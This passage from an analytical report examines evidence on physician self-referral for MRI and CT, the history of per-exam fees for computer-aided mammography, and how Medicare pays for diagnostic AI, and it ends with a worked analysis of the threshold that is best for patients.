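| Never self-referred | 20.6 | 19.2 | –6.8% | 59.1 | 58.1 | –1.7% |
| Self-referred throughout | 47.0 | 45.4 | –3.4% | 89.6 | 87.3 | –2.6% |

This design is stronger because it compares switchers with their own earlier ordering. A doctor's specialty, training and fondness for scans affect the 2008 and 2010 figures about equally, so they largely cancel out of the change between the two years. The other two groups show how ordering changed among doctors in general. Switchers averaged 16.9 more MRI orders in 2010 than in 2008, while providers who never self-referred averaged 1.4 fewer, a difference of about 18 scans.

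The design doesn't rule out other changes that happen at the same time as the switch. A doctor who joins a larger group may see more patients, or patients with different problems. GAO therefore looked separately at switchers who had stayed in the same practice, and found that their MRI orders rose by 21.0% and their CT orders by 14.4%. These increases are still larger than those for other doctors, but far smaller than 67%.

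The smaller figures may be too low. GAO assumed that a doctor had stayed in the same practice if the organisation they most often sent patients to for scans had not changed between 2007 and 2010. This would exclude a doctor who bought a scanner and then sent most patients to it, so the subgroup probably leans towards doctors who used their new machine less. The 67% probably overstates the effect of ownership alone, and the 21% may understate it.

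GAO's best-known estimate is that self-referring providers made about 400,000 more referrals in 2010 than they otherwise would have, costing Medicare $109 million. GAO compared self-referrers' scans per patient with those of other providers of the same specialty and practice size, rather than tracking providers who began self-referring, and found an excess of 143,303 MRIs and 283,725 CTs. The estimate leaves out specialties with few self-referrers, which lowers it, and attributes the whole remaining gap to self-referral, which probably inflates it. The $109 million is only about 2.6% of the $4.2 billion that Medicare spent on MRI and CT under its physician fee schedule that year. GAO did not assess whether any of the scans were necessary.

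*Acquisition of MRI equipment by doctors drives up imaging use and spending* (2010), by the Stanford health economist Laurence Baker, followed orthopaedists and neurologists who began billing for MRI between 1999 and 2005. According to AuntMinnie's *Health Affairs articles explode self-referral myths* (2010), the orthopaedists' rate of MRIs within 30 days of a first visit rose from 74 to 103 per 1,000 visits, or about 38%. The neurologists' rate rose from 241 to 287, or about 20%. Spending on these patients' other care also rose.

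### From a scan to an operation

Other spending could have risen because extra scans lead to extra treatment, or because doctors who buy scanners also start to treat more intensively. Shreibati and Baker (2011), in *The relationship between low back magnetic resonance imaging, surgery, and spending*, tried to isolate the effect of the scan itself. They studied new episodes of low back pain with no specific cause in claims from 1998 to 2005 for a 20% sample of Medicare patients.

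Severe pain makes both an MRI and an operation more likely, so the researchers could not simply compare patients who had a scan with patients who did not. They used a method called instrumental variables, which relies on an outside event that changes a patient's chance of a scan but is unrelated to how bad their back is. Here the event was the doctor's acquisition of an MRI machine. The method in effect divides the rise in operations by the rise in scans, which estimates how many operations each extra scan leads to among patients who were scanned only because their doctor had a machine.

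Among orthopaedists' patients, having an MRI raised the chance of surgery by 34 percentage points. Health Imaging's *Study: In-office MRI leads to more back surgeries* reports about 2.5 more scans per 100 patients after an orthopaedist acquired a machine, which implies slightly less than one extra operation per 100 patients. It also reports $4,161 in extra spending over a year, compared with roughly $500 for the scan. Newswise's *When Doctors Own or Lease MRI, Back Scans and Surgery More Likely* instead reports a 34% higher chance of surgery for every patient who saw such an orthopaedist, whether or not they had a scan.

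The estimate assumes that getting a machine affects surgery only through scans. If the orthopaedists also became more willing to operate for another reason, such as joining a practice that operates more often, the method would wrongly attribute those extra operations to scanning. If 0.4 of the 0.85 extra operations per 100 patients came about this way, the effect of a scan would be 18 percentage points, about half the published figure.

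After acquiring MRI machines, primary care doctors increased their scanning by 32% and orthopaedists by 13%, according to Newswise, but the primary care doctors' patients had no significant rise in surgery. A plausible explanation is that orthopaedists perform back surgery themselves and primary care doctors do not. Shreibati and Baker could not tell whether the extra operations helped. They noted that some might have, although there was no definitive evidence that either MRI or surgery improves outcomes for low back pain.

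### A study that found no effect

Ohsfeldt, Li and Schneider (2015), in *In-office magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) equipment ownership and MRI volume*, reached the opposite conclusion about volume. They surveyed orthopaedic practices with support from the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons, whose members benefit from owning scanners. Radiologists, who lose business to self-referral, did many of the studies on the other side. Ohsfeldt, Li and Schneider matched 23 practices that acquired their first MRI machine between 2007 and 2009 with 23 that had none, and compared each doctor's Medicare scans in the year before the purchase with those in the year after.

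Practices that bought MRI machines ordered MRIs at 1.46% of Medicare visits before the purchase and 1.53% afterwards. In the other practices, the rate rose from 0.60% to 0.92%. The buyers ordered more than twice as many scans per visit as the other practices before they owned a machine, and their use grew more slowly afterwards. After adjusting for differences between the practices, Ohsfeldt and colleagues found no significant effect of buying a machine in any version of the analysis.

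The high starting rate is good evidence that practices that already order many scans are the ones that buy scanners, so simple cross-sectional comparisons overstate the effect of ownership. The null result is weaker evidence that ownership has no effect. The two groups were still quite different, since 80% of the doctors in the buying practices worked in groups of more than ten providers, against 35% of the others. The estimates are also imprecise. The p-values imply that the simplest version of the analysis is compatible with a rise of up to about 40% in the buyers' scans, as large as the one Baker found, while the version with the most adjustments is compatible with a rise of only up to about 13%.

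Ohsfeldt and colleagues object that many earlier studies inferred ownership from referral patterns and then used it to explain the same patterns. This criticism partly applies to GAO, which inferred self-referral from who performed the scans. Ohsfeldt and colleagues instead asked practices directly when they bought their machines, but their survey depended on practices linking the right doctors to the right years, and mistakes there would hide a real effect. On balance, GAO's large sample and Baker's results make some increase in imaging volume more likely than none, though probably well short of the doubling or quadrupling found in the early cross-sectional studies.

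### What a normal scan reveals

A rise in volume does not show that the extra scans were unnecessary. One way to investigate this is to measure the share of scans that come back normal. A doctor who orders scans for patients with weaker signs of disease should, other things being equal, get a higher share of normal results. The doctor's decision to order a scan is a bit like a program's flag, and the share of scans that turn out abnormal is like the flag's positive predictive value.

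Paxton, Lungren and colleagues applied this measure to lower back scans in *A Case Study in Lumbar Spine MRI and Physician Self-referral of Imaging* (2011), and published the full study in 2012. They compared scans ordered by doctors with a financial interest in the machine with scans ordered by doctors without one. According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), 106 scans (42%) were normal in the first group and 57 (23%) in the second, which implies about 250 scans in each group. The abnormal scans showed similar numbers of lesions in both groups, which suggests that the patients who did have disease were about equally ill. In 2013 Lungren and colleagues repeated the comparison with knee MRIs and found a smaller gap, with about a third more normal scans among the doctors who had a financial interest.

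These results fit the idea that a financial interest leads doctors to order scans more readily. But in the back study, the doctors with a financial interest also scanned younger patients, who tend to have less wear in their spines and so more normal scans. The share of normal scans can't show whether these doctors were too quick to scan young people or saw more of them. It is also an imperfect measure of unnecessary scanning, because a normal scan can rule out something serious, and what an abnormal back scan shows is only weakly related to the patient's pain.

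The share of normal scans is even harder to interpret when it is similar for doctors who order different numbers of scans. Suppose two doctors each see 1,000 comparable patients. The first scans 100 and the second scans 200, and 25% of each doctor's scans are normal. The second doctor has found 75 more abnormalities. The extra scans may have been as justified as the first 100, in which case the first doctor is missing disease. But if most people of the patients' age have some abnormality in their spines, scanning patients at random would give much the same share, and the extra 75 findings could be harmless. To tell which is true, we would need to know what happened to the extra patients afterwards.

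The same difficulty affects studies that judge scans against guidelines. Among privately insured patients in Massachusetts from 2010 to 2013, about 23% of MRIs for back, knee and shoulder pain were inappropriate, and self-referred scans were no more likely to be inappropriate than others. But if self-referring doctors order more scans per patient, the same rate still produces more inappropriate scans per patient.

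Ogundeji, Quinn and colleagues (2025), in *Physician payment models and cardiac imaging in patients at low cardiovascular risk*, looked only at patients who seldom need heart imaging. Their study covered 398,095 adults in Alberta, Canada, who saw a specialist for a heart-related reason but had no diagnosed heart disease and few of the usual risk factors. Private for-profit facilities do nearly all outpatient heart imaging there, at public expense. Of the patients who saw fee-for-service cardiologists, 73.3% had a heart test, compared with 18.6% of those who saw salaried cardiologists.

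This comparison mixes the effect of fee-for-service payment with the effect of having a financial stake in the test, so Ogundeji and colleagues also split the fee-for-service cardiologists into those who billed for interpreting heart tests and those who didn't. Patients of those who billed for interpretation had 3.37 times the odds of being tested. For example, if half of the other group's patients were tested, about 77% of theirs would be. The gap between salaried cardiologists and fee-for-service cardiologists who didn't interpret tests was smaller and only borderline statistically significant. So the fee for the test itself seems to have mattered more than fee-for-service payment in general. The main weakness is that the records didn't include symptoms, and patients with more worrying symptoms may have gone to the cardiologists who interpret tests.

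Self-referral adds to overuse, but doctors can also order many unnecessary scans when they have no financial stake in them. Bach (2016) reports in *Study finds lower back MRIs overused at VA* that 30% to 50% of lower back MRIs at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which pays its doctors salaries, were inappropriate in the 2012 fiscal year. Habit, patients' wishes and fear of missing something probably play a part.

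### The Stark law and its exception for in-office services

In 1989, Congress passed the first version of the Stark law, named after its sponsor, Pete Stark, to restrict self-referral. The law took effect in 1992 and barred doctors from referring Medicare patients to clinical laboratories in which they had a financial interest. Congress later extended the ban to Medicaid and to other services, including MRI and CT. The ban applies even when a test is needed.

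The law makes an exception for services that doctors provide in their own offices. The rationale is convenience, since a doctor who suspects a broken wrist can take an X-ray, read it and treat the patient in one visit. The exception also covers MRI and CT, and Newswise reports that it has been read to include scans done outside the office on machines that doctors lease by the scan.

Convenience is a much better argument for self-referral of X-rays than of advanced scans. Researchers at the American College of Radiology found that patients of self-referring doctors got X-rays on the day of their visit almost 75% of the time, according to AuntMinnie, but CT or MRI scans only 15% of the time. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, put the same-day figure for brain MRI at 8.4%. Another study from the College found that self-referral raised the cost of an episode of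 illness by 4% to 10% without shortening the illness, except for X-rays for some common conditions. The College's members compete with self-referring doctors, but the Commission's figures also suggest that same-day advanced scans are uncommon.

Ohsfeldt and colleagues understand convenience more broadly. A practice with its own machine controls the schedule, and its patients don't have to find and travel to another facility, so they may be more likely to complete their treatment. Ohsfeldt and colleagues also cite a randomised trial in which patients with low back pain who had early imaging did better than those who had it later. If doctors without a scanner order too few scans, that explains part of the gap between them and doctors who own one. None of the ownership studies measured patients' health in enough detail to rule this out.

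Regulators have narrowed the exception and related loopholes a little. According to GAO, a rule has barred "per-click" leases since October 2009. In these leases, a doctor rents a machine to a hospital, sends patients there and collects a fee for each scan. Since 2011, doctors who self-refer for MRI or CT have had to tell patients that they can go elsewhere and give them a list of alternatives. GAO also recommended that Medicare mark self-referred scans on claims, pay less for them when the same provider orders and performs the scan, and check that they are appropriate. The health department replied that doctors could easily avoid a lower fee by having a partner perform the scan, or might order more scans to protect their income. As of February 2024, GAO listed all three recommendations as open and reported that the department had no plans to act on them.

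### Which AI arrangements resemble self-referral

In all the studies above, the person who profits from the test also decides who gets it. Some uses of diagnostic AI share this feature, but when a vendor sells software to a hospital, the two roles are usually separate.

| Arrangement | Who decides to run the analysis | Who earns more from each one | Resemblance to self-referral |
|---|---|---|---|
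| A clinic photographs diabetic patients' eyes and bills for the program's reading | The clinic's own staff | The clinic | Close |
| A radiology group adds a billable analysis to a scan that another doctor ordered | The radiology group | The radiology group | Partial |
| A hospital runs a program on every chest CT and bills for each analysis | Hospital managers, once for all patients | The hospital | Partial |
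| A hospital pays a developer per analysis and can't bill for it | The hospital | The developer | Little |

The eye clinic is the closest equivalent to an orthopaedist who owns a scanner, and the evidence suggests that it will run more exams than a clinic that sends patients elsewhere. It has a better case for the in-office exception than most MRI owners, because the result can be ready before the patient leaves. A rise in eye exams is also less worrying than a rise in back scans, because many diabetic patients miss their recommended eye exam.

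The radiology group is harder to classify. Pathologists faced a similar question about the extra stains they order after a first look at a biopsy. Richard Friedberg of the College of American Pathologists told Anne Paxton (2012), in *GAO: With self-referral, CT, MRI volumes soar*, that this differs from self-referral because the surgeon decides how many specimens there are. But the pathologist still decides how many stains to order. Similarly, a radiology group may not control how many CTs arrive but fully control how many paid programs it runs on each.

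When a hospital runs the software automatically, the hospital gets the profit, and the doctor who ordered the CT may earn nothing from the analysis. The studies of small practices can't show how strongly a hospital responds to that profit. Friedberg raised the same uncertainty about medical groups, asking at what size a referral from one member to another stops being self-referral.

A developer that is paid per click is in roughly the position of a radiologist, who earns money from each scan but depends on others to order it. Neither can send a patient for the first scan, but a radiologist can recommend a follow-up scan in the report, and a program can prompt one with a flag. Some radiologists therefore go too far when they argue that depending on referrals protects them from conflicts of interest altogether. *Competence of radiologists in cardiac CT and MR imaging in Europe* argues that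 a specialty which works on referral can't refer patients to itself, which is too strong for the same reason.

The Medicare rule against per-click leases doesn't obviously bear on per-click software fees either, because under those leases the money went to the doctor who sent the patients. With software, the hospital usually orders the analysis and pays a separate company for it. The same conflict would arise if the ordering doctors owned shares in the developer or received part of its fee, or if one company both made the software and treated the patients. Medicare's ACCESS pilot brings technology companies closer to doing both, but it ties their payment to patients' health goals, so running more analyses doesn't by itself earn them more.

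## Diagnostic software paid per use: from computer-aided mammography to current AI

Developers of diagnostic software seldom order tests themselves, but premise 3 of the argument is that their revenue depends on how often hospitals use their products, or on what the products' flags lead to. Software that looks for cancer on mammograms is the longest test of this premise, because American insurers paid for it per exam for about 15 years.

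### An extra fee on each mammogram

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software searches a mammogram for patterns that resemble tumours and flags them. The radiologist first reads the images without the flags, then turns them on and looks again at those spots. The radiologist decides whether to recall the woman, which means calling her back for more tests.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first CAD system in 1998. Congress then told Medicare to pay for CAD, and payments began in 2001. Medicare paid roughly $10 to $20 extra per screening mammogram in the early years and about $7 by 2015. Private insurers often paid more than $20.

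Clinics mostly bought CAD as equipment, though some manufacturers also offered leases priced per exam. A clinic that owned its system earned a fee for each exam but, like a hospital with a flat licence, paid almost nothing for each additional one. If a system cost $150,000 and the fee was $15, the clinic would recover the cost after 10,000 exams. Each later exam would bring in $15 and take only a little of the radiologist's time.

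Clinics adopted CAD quickly. In a study described below, Joshua Fenton and colleagues found that the share of screening mammograms read with CAD among older women in Medicare rose from 3.6% in 2001 to 60.5% in 2006. Vijay Rao and colleagues (2010) put the share at 74% by 2008. By 2016, about nine in ten American facilities with digital mammography had CAD. Fenton's group estimated the direct cost to Medicare at more than $30 million a year, and Constance Lehman and colleagues (2015) estimated the cost to all American insurers at more than $400 million a year. Any extra recalls and biopsies would add to these costs.

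### Recalls, biopsies and cancers found

The early case for CAD rested largely on studies that ran the software on old mammograms in which radiologists had overlooked a cancer. The software marked many of the missed tumours. Those studies couldn't show how well radiologists would perform with CAD in ordinary practice, where most marks are wrong and radiologists have to decide which to take seriously.

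Fenton and colleagues (2007) studied CAD in ordinary practice in *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, using records of 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 facilities in Colorado, New Hampshire and Washington between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities adopted CAD during that time, so the researchers could compare them before and after adoption.

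| Seven facilities that adopted CAD | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |
| Positive predictive value of a recall | 4.1% | 3.2% |

The biopsy rate rose by about 20%. The changes in specificity and biopsies were statistically significant, while the changes in sensitivity and in cancers found were not. Fenton and colleagues estimated that, if the gain in sensitivity was real, finding one more cancer took about 157 more recalls and 15 more biopsies. If the number of cancers found is the better guide, it took over 600 more recalls, but this estimate could easily shift by chance because it rests on such a small difference.

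Seven facilities is a small sample, and radiologists who had just started using CAD may have overreacted to its marks. In 2011 Fenton and colleagues published a larger study of 1.6 million film mammograms at 90 facilities, 25 of which adopted CAD and used it for an average of more than two years. They again found lower specificity with CAD and no clear gain in sensitivity. The adjusted odds ratio for specificity was 0.87, or roughly one more false alarm per 100 healthy women, compared with three in the 2007 study.

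*Short-Term Outcomes of Screening Mammography Using Computer-Aided Detection* (2013) linked Medicare claims to cancer registries for 163,099 women aged 67 to 89, who had 409,459 mammograms from 2001 to 2006. Women who turned out not to have cancer had 28% higher odds of a follow-up diagnostic mammogram and 10% higher odds of a biopsy if the clinic had used CAD. Invasive cancers were equally common with and without CAD. With CAD, women had 17% higher odds of being diagnosed with ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts that may never become dangerous. Some of these extra diagnoses were probably overdiagnosis.

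The Medicare study also contains the best evidence in CAD's favour. Among women with invasive cancer, those screened with CAD had 27% higher odds of being diagnosed at an early stage (I or II). Finding the same cancers earlier could save lives, but the study didn't measure deaths. Clinics that adopted CAD early may also have differed from other clinics in ways that claims don't record.

Lehman and colleagues studied digital mammograms, which were replacing film, in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*. They compared 495,818 exams read with CAD between 2003 and 2009 to 129,807 read without it. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, and specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 exams either way, but slightly more were ductal carcinoma in situ with CAD (1.2 per 1,000, against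 0.9).

Because radiologists differ in skill, Lehman and colleagues also looked at 107 who had read exams both with and without CAD. These radiologists were more likely to miss cancers when they used CAD, perhaps because some relied on the software and looked less carefully at places it hadn't marked. The confidence interval ranges from almost no effect to a large one, but the result does not support paying extra for CAD.

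### Whether the fee spread a tool of little benefit

The timing suggests that the fee did much to spread CAD. Few clinics used it in the three years between FDA approval and Medicare's first payments, but within five years of those payments most Medicare mammograms involved it. Its use kept growing after the unfavourable results of 2007. In Britain, where the national screening programme pays no extra fee for reading with software, CAD never became routine.

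This evidence doesn't separate the effect of the fee from other causes. Clinics were replacing film with digital equipment in the same years, which made CAD easier to add, and radiologists may have hoped it would protect them from lawsuits over missed cancers. In British screening, two people usually read each mammogram, which leaves less for software to add. The evidence also lacks a comparison between similar American clinics that could and couldn't bill for CAD. The fee probably sped up adoption a good deal, but nobody can say how many clinics would have bought CAD without it.

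In January 2017 Medicare stopped paying separately for CAD and included it in the price of the mammogram. This change might have allowed that comparison, but the new billing code covers mammograms read with or without CAD, so claims no longer record which clinics use it. The change seems to have had more to do with coding practice than with the evidence on accuracy. The bodies that maintain American billing codes tend to merge services that doctors usually bill together, and by then most mammograms involved CAD.

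### Whether the fee caused the false marks

The case that the fee caused the false marks is much weaker. A clinic earned the same CAD fee whether the software placed no marks on an exam or ten, so any incentive for more marks had to come from follow-up services. A recall usually leads to a diagnostic mammogram, which the clinic could bill for, sometimes with a second CAD fee, and occasionally to a biopsy. In principle, then, at least the clinics that did their own follow-up had a financial motive to want more marks.

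CAD also seems to have raised recalls where nobody earned a fee for using it. Fiona Gilbert and colleagues (2008) ran a trial of 31,057 women in the British screening programme, comparing the usual two readers with a single reader using CAD. Among women whose mammograms went through both procedures, two readers found 199 of 227 cancers and one reader with CAD found 198. The recall rates were 3.4% for two readers and 3.9% for one reader with CAD.

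Lehman's results also count against the fee as a cause of false alarms. Insurers paid per exam throughout those years, yet specificity was about the same with and without CAD. If the fee had caused the earlier loss of specificity, the loss should have continued for as long as insurers paid it. Better software, digital images, or radiologists who had learned to ignore most marks could each explain why the loss disappeared.

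The false marks have an ordinary technical explanation. Only about five in 1,000 women screened have cancer, and early systems placed around two false marks on a typical normal exam. Manufacturers won approval by showing that CAD caught cancers radiologists had missed, which rewarded sensitivity regardless of later payment terms. Some products also let the clinic choose between settings with more or fewer marks. Comparing the settings chosen by clinics paid per exam with those chosen by other clinics would directly test whether per-use payment encourages overflagging, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

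CAD is fairly good evidence that per-use payment can lead to overuse, but poor evidence that it leads to overflagging. It supports only a limited form of premise 3. Manufacturers' sales depended partly on a fee that their customers collected, and iCAD, one of the main manufacturers, warned investors that lower reimbursement could hurt its business. But a company that sells equipment earns money by selling to more clinics, and the number of exams matters to it mainly because busier clinics recover the price sooner.

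### How insurers pay for AI now

With current AI products, the developer's revenue often depends more closely on use. American doctors and hospitals bill with standard codes, and a few of these now cover a single analysis by software. The amount Medicare pays and the way it sets that amount vary widely.

| Software | Setting | Medicare payment | Basis of the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease (code 92229) | Clinics | $45 to $64 per exam (2022) | Copied from another eye service |
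| Coronary plaque on heart CT (code 75577) | Hospital outpatient departments | $950.50 per analysis (2026) | Midpoint of a cost band |
| 3D models of anatomy for planning surgery (code C8001) | Hospital outpatient departments | $131.46 per use (2026) | Price of a group of existing services |
| Stroke alerts from brain scans (Viz LVO) | Inpatient care | Up to $1,040 per episode (from late 2020) | 65% of estimated cost, in costly cases only |

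The coronary plaque figure comes from the American College of Cardiology's *Highlights From the 2026 Hospital OPPS Final Rule* (2025), and the 3D model figure comes from the American College of Radiology's *CY2026 HOPPS Final Rule ACR Detailed Summary*. Plaque software measures the amount and type of fatty material built up in the heart's arteries. Medicare's outpatient system sorts services into groups and pays the same price for every service in a group. A service without reliable cost data can go into a "new technology" group, which covers a band of estimated costs, and Medicare pays the midpoint. Plaque analysis is in the $901 to $1,000 band, so Medicare pays $950.50. Running the software on one more scan presumably costs far less.

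A fee of that size gives hospitals a strong reason to run the software, unless most of it goes to the developer. Patients without supplementary insurance have some reason to object, because they normally owe 20% of the outpatient rate, or about $190 here. Medicare's regional contractors have also limited coverage of plaque analysis, generally to symptomatic patients whose CT already shows some disease.

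In eye screening, both the clinic and the developer can gain from each use. When Medicare was first pricing code 92229, the committee that advises it on doctors' fees recommended counting $25 per exam for the AI analysis, which suggests developers were charging about that much. A clinic that pays $25 and collects $45 to $64 keeps $20 to $39 before paying for staff time and the camera.

Heartflow depends on use even more directly. Its software estimates from a heart CT how much a narrowed artery restricts blood flow. When the company went public in 2025, it reported about $126 million in revenue for the previous year, nearly all from fees for individual analyses. Premise 3 holds for a company like this. Its revenue isn't evidence of overuse, though, because the analysis can spare patients a more invasive test. In the British FORECAST trial (2021), 19% of patients assigned to the software had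 an invasive examination of their arteries, compared with 25% of patients who had usual care, and total costs were about the same.

Inpatient add-on payments give hospitals a weaker incentive than the maximum amounts suggest. A hospital gets one only when the cost of treating the patient exceeds Medicare's normal payment, and it gets at most 65% of the cost of the new technology. A hospital that pays a developer per use can't make money on the add-on alone. A hospital with a flat subscription might, because its cost per patient is an estimate that depends on the number of patients. For Viz LVO, Medicare based its estimate on a subscription of about $25,000 a year per hospital, which 25 add-on payments at the maximum rate would more than cover.

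Medicare is still approving such payments for AI, but it is making them harder to get for some products. Imaging Technology News' *CMS to Reimburse AI Triage Solution Built on CT Diagnostic Foundation Model* (2026) reports that the developer Aidoc announced in August that Medicare had approved one for a program that looks for a broad set of acute conditions on CT scans. Some products with a special form of FDA approval previously needed only to show that they were costly, but HFMA's *FY 2027 IPPS LTCH PPS Final Rule Summary* (2026), from an association of healthcare finance managers, reports that Medicare is ending this route. Developers that would have used it will also have to show that their technology is new and a substantial clinical improvement.

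In outpatient care, software that measures something seems to get reimbursed more easily than software that points to possible disease. The radiologist Lauren Nicola said in Diagnostic Imaging's *Where We Are Seeing Traction with AI Reimbursement for Quantitative Algorithms* (2026) that quantitative algorithms are making progress on outpatient reimbursement. This limits how much overflagging Medicare's fees could cause, because many of the programs whose main output is a flag, and whose threshold could therefore be too low, earn no extra payment from Medicare. Eye screening and the inpatient alert programs are exceptions.

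### Mammography again, with patients paying

Some American clinics again charge for software on each mammogram, but now they charge the patient. RadNet, a large chain of imaging centres that also owns an AI developer, offers women an AI-supported reading for about $40. Because RadNet makes the software, performs the scan and collects the fee, it is closer to self-referral than a hospital that buys software from another company.

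At a 2024 radiology conference, RadNet's researchers presented results for 747,604 women screened over a year, 36% of whom had paid for the AI programme. Radiologists found 43% more cancers per 1,000 exams among the women who paid. The researchers attributed about half of this increase to the AI programme and the rest to women at higher risk choosing to pay. The women who paid were 21% more likely to be recalled, but their mammograms had a 15% higher positive predictive value, whereas CAD had lowered that value in Fenton's first study. Because higher-risk women would raise the value in any case, the comparison doesn't show whether RadNet's threshold is right.

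Stronger evidence on current software comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in a Swedish public screening programme. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual two readers, and the false positive rate was almost the same (1.5% with AI and 1.4% without). A fee that speeds adoption of a tool this good could help patients much more than the CAD fee did. The history of CAD is therefore a better guide to how quickly clinics respond to a fee than to whether patients benefit.

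### How much doctors use the billable products

Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues measured uptake in *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (NEJM AI, 2023). They searched 11 billion American claims from January 2018 to June 2023 for codes that cover AI and found 16 kinds of procedure. Only two had more than 10,000 claims. Analysis of blood flow in the heart's arteries had 67,306, and AI screening for diabetic eye disease had 15,097.

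Use of both grew after Medicare began to pay, in 2018 for the heart analysis and in 2021 for the eye exam. It is hard to tell whether the payments caused the growth, because the billing codes were introduced at about the same time, leaving hardly any earlier period for comparison. Claims also omit every use that a hospital can't bill for, including most radiology AI, so counts based on them tend to show AI concentrated where insurers pay.

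Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026) describes a more recent report in which the data company MedScout concluded that reimbursement determines which imaging AI tools become widely used. MedScout also found that a shortage of radiologists is leading hospitals to buy AI to increase capacity. A hospital that buys software for that reason may want it even without a fee, and has little reason to want extra false alarms, which take up radiologists' time.

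The eye exam has spread far more slowly than CAD did. Tens of millions of Americans have diabetes, so 15,097 claims in two and a half years is very few, even allowing for gaps in the data. Wu and colleagues also found that medical AI was used more in richer areas, in cities and near academic hospitals, which suggests that many patients who might benefit don't get it.

The difference probably lies in what a clinic has to do to earn the fee. CAD ran on mammograms that millions of women were already having, and the clinic only had to install it. To bill for the AI eye exam, a primary care practice has to buy a camera, train someone to use it and fit the photograph into a short visit. If so, a fee spreads software fastest when the software runs on scans that hospitals already take in large numbers. Plaque analysis runs on such scans, as do the chest CT programs that Medicare doesn't pay for.

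### How the regulator has treated per-click fees

Medicare builds a doctor's fee from the doctor's work, the practice's expenses and the cost of liability insurance. According to a July 2026 alert from the law firm WSGR, software fits this formula badly because a program that reads a scan by itself involves almost no work by a doctor. Nearly all of its price therefore has to come from practice expenses, which Medicare estimates largely from surveys done in the late 2000s.

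In its rule for 2021, CMS declined to count the recommended $25 per-use fee for code 92229 as a direct cost and left regional contractors to set the price. For 2022 it set a national price by copying the value of another code, 92325, which covers adjusting a contact lens. This odd-looking choice broke the link between Medicare's payment and the developer's price. If CMS had accepted the $25 fee, a developer that raised its charge could have argued for a higher Medicare payment to match. Under the copied price, if a clinic collects $45 and the developer raises its charge from $25 to $40, the clinic keeps $5 instead of $20 and has good reason to complain. The developer still earns more when clinics do more exams.

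CMS returned to the problem in its July 2026 proposal on "Software as a Medical Service". Discoveries in Health Policy reports that CMS treated per-click fees as a matter of programme integrity, Medicare's term for guarding against fraud, waste and abuse. If such a fee rewards someone for running the software more often, Medicare would be paying for that incentive by covering the fee. WSGR notes that most of the 36 codes already existed, so the proposal would mainly change how CMS classifies these services and, for some, how it pays for them.

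Claims for the software would carry a new label, "O1", which the law firm Reed Smith says would let CMS track them. That would avoid what happened with CAD, where claims stopped showing which clinics used the software. CMS would pay the full fee for each analysis unless it applied a discount on which it asked for comments. Under that discount, it would pay in full for the most expensive service and half for the others. A hospital that ran two programs on one heart CT, each priced at $950.50, would collect $1,901 without the discount and about $1,426 with it. The second program would bring in only $475 with the discount, so the hospital would lose money on it if the developer charged $600.

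CMS considered going further and packaging some of the software, so that hospitals would get no separate payment for it. Medicare did much the same to CAD in 2017. According to Discoveries in Health Policy, CMS decided against this for now because it could interrupt patients' access. The agency kept the incentive to protect uptake, which is reasonable if most of these tools are underused but expensive otherwise.

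The proposal also covers algorithms that reanalyse laboratory data. WSGR counts 10 codes that would move from the laboratory fee schedule to outpatient payment, because the software needs no certified laboratory once the original test is done. The software also needs no new sample, so a company could in principle run several paid analyses on the same stored data. This is the only part of the proposal where the number of scans or samples does not limit the number of paid analyses.

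CMS issued the final outpatient rule in the first week of November 2026. Muoio (2026) reports in *CMS’ final 2027 outpatient pay rule brings hospitals little relief on 340B* that CMS moderated the changes hospitals had opposed but left them largely intact. CMS recognized software as a medical service, as Bettelheim reported that month, but left prices dependent on the individual code. It has described its approach as interim while it works on a permanent method.

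Congress may settle part of the matter first. The Health Tech Investment Act would require Medicare to place "algorithm-based healthcare services" in the new technology groups, based on cost data from manufacturers, and keep them there for at least five years. It would cover only software in devices that the FDA has cleared or approved. WSGR reported in July 2026 that neither the Senate nor the House version had left committee. Five years of stable prices would make it easier for developers to invest. But the "cost" of software to a hospital is mostly the developer's price, so the bill would let developers influence the fee, which CMS had prevented in 2021. It would also make it hard for Medicare to cut the fee as computing gets cheaper.

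## Which kinds of fee reward a lower threshold

Premise 4 is that developers control thresholds and other design choices that affect their revenue. The history of computer-aided mammography doesn't settle whether this is true. But once we know which threshold is best for patients, we can calculate what the developer and the hospital would each gain by moving away from it.

### The best threshold for patients

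As a threshold falls, each extra true case found comes with more false alarms. The table below uses the earlier example of 10,000 scans, 100 of which show the disease. It compares thresholds A and B with a stricter threshold, S, which has 70% sensitivity and 98% specificity.

| Step | Extra true cases | Extra false alarms | False alarms per extra case |
|---|---|---|---|
| From flagging nobody to S | 70 | 198 | 3 |
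| From S to A | 15 | 297 | 20 |
| From A to B | 7 | 693 | 99 |
| From B to flagging everybody | 8 | 8,712 | 1,089 |

A step helps patients if finding one case is worth more false alarms to them than the last column shows. If finding a case is worth 50 false alarms, they do best at A.

The general rule uses the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate, the share of healthy cases that the program flags, for every possible threshold. Let *p* be the share of people scanned who have the disease. As before, *V* is the value to patients of finding one case and *C* is the harm of one false alarm. The net benefit per person scanned is

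*pV* × sensitivity − (1 − *p*)*C* × false-positive rate

Lowering the threshold a little raises both rates. Patients gain from this as long as

(rise in sensitivity) / (rise in false-positive rate) > (1 − *p*)*C* / (*pV*)

The left side is the slope of the ROC curve. For a correctly specified model the curve is concave, as Feng, Hong and colleagues explain in *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms* (2023), so its slope falls as the threshold drops. The best threshold is where the slope has fallen to (1 − *p*)*C*/(*pV*). In the example, *V* is 50*C*, so this value is 99/50, or about 2. The slope is 5 between S and A and 1 between A and B, so patients gain from the move from S to A and lose from the move from A to B.

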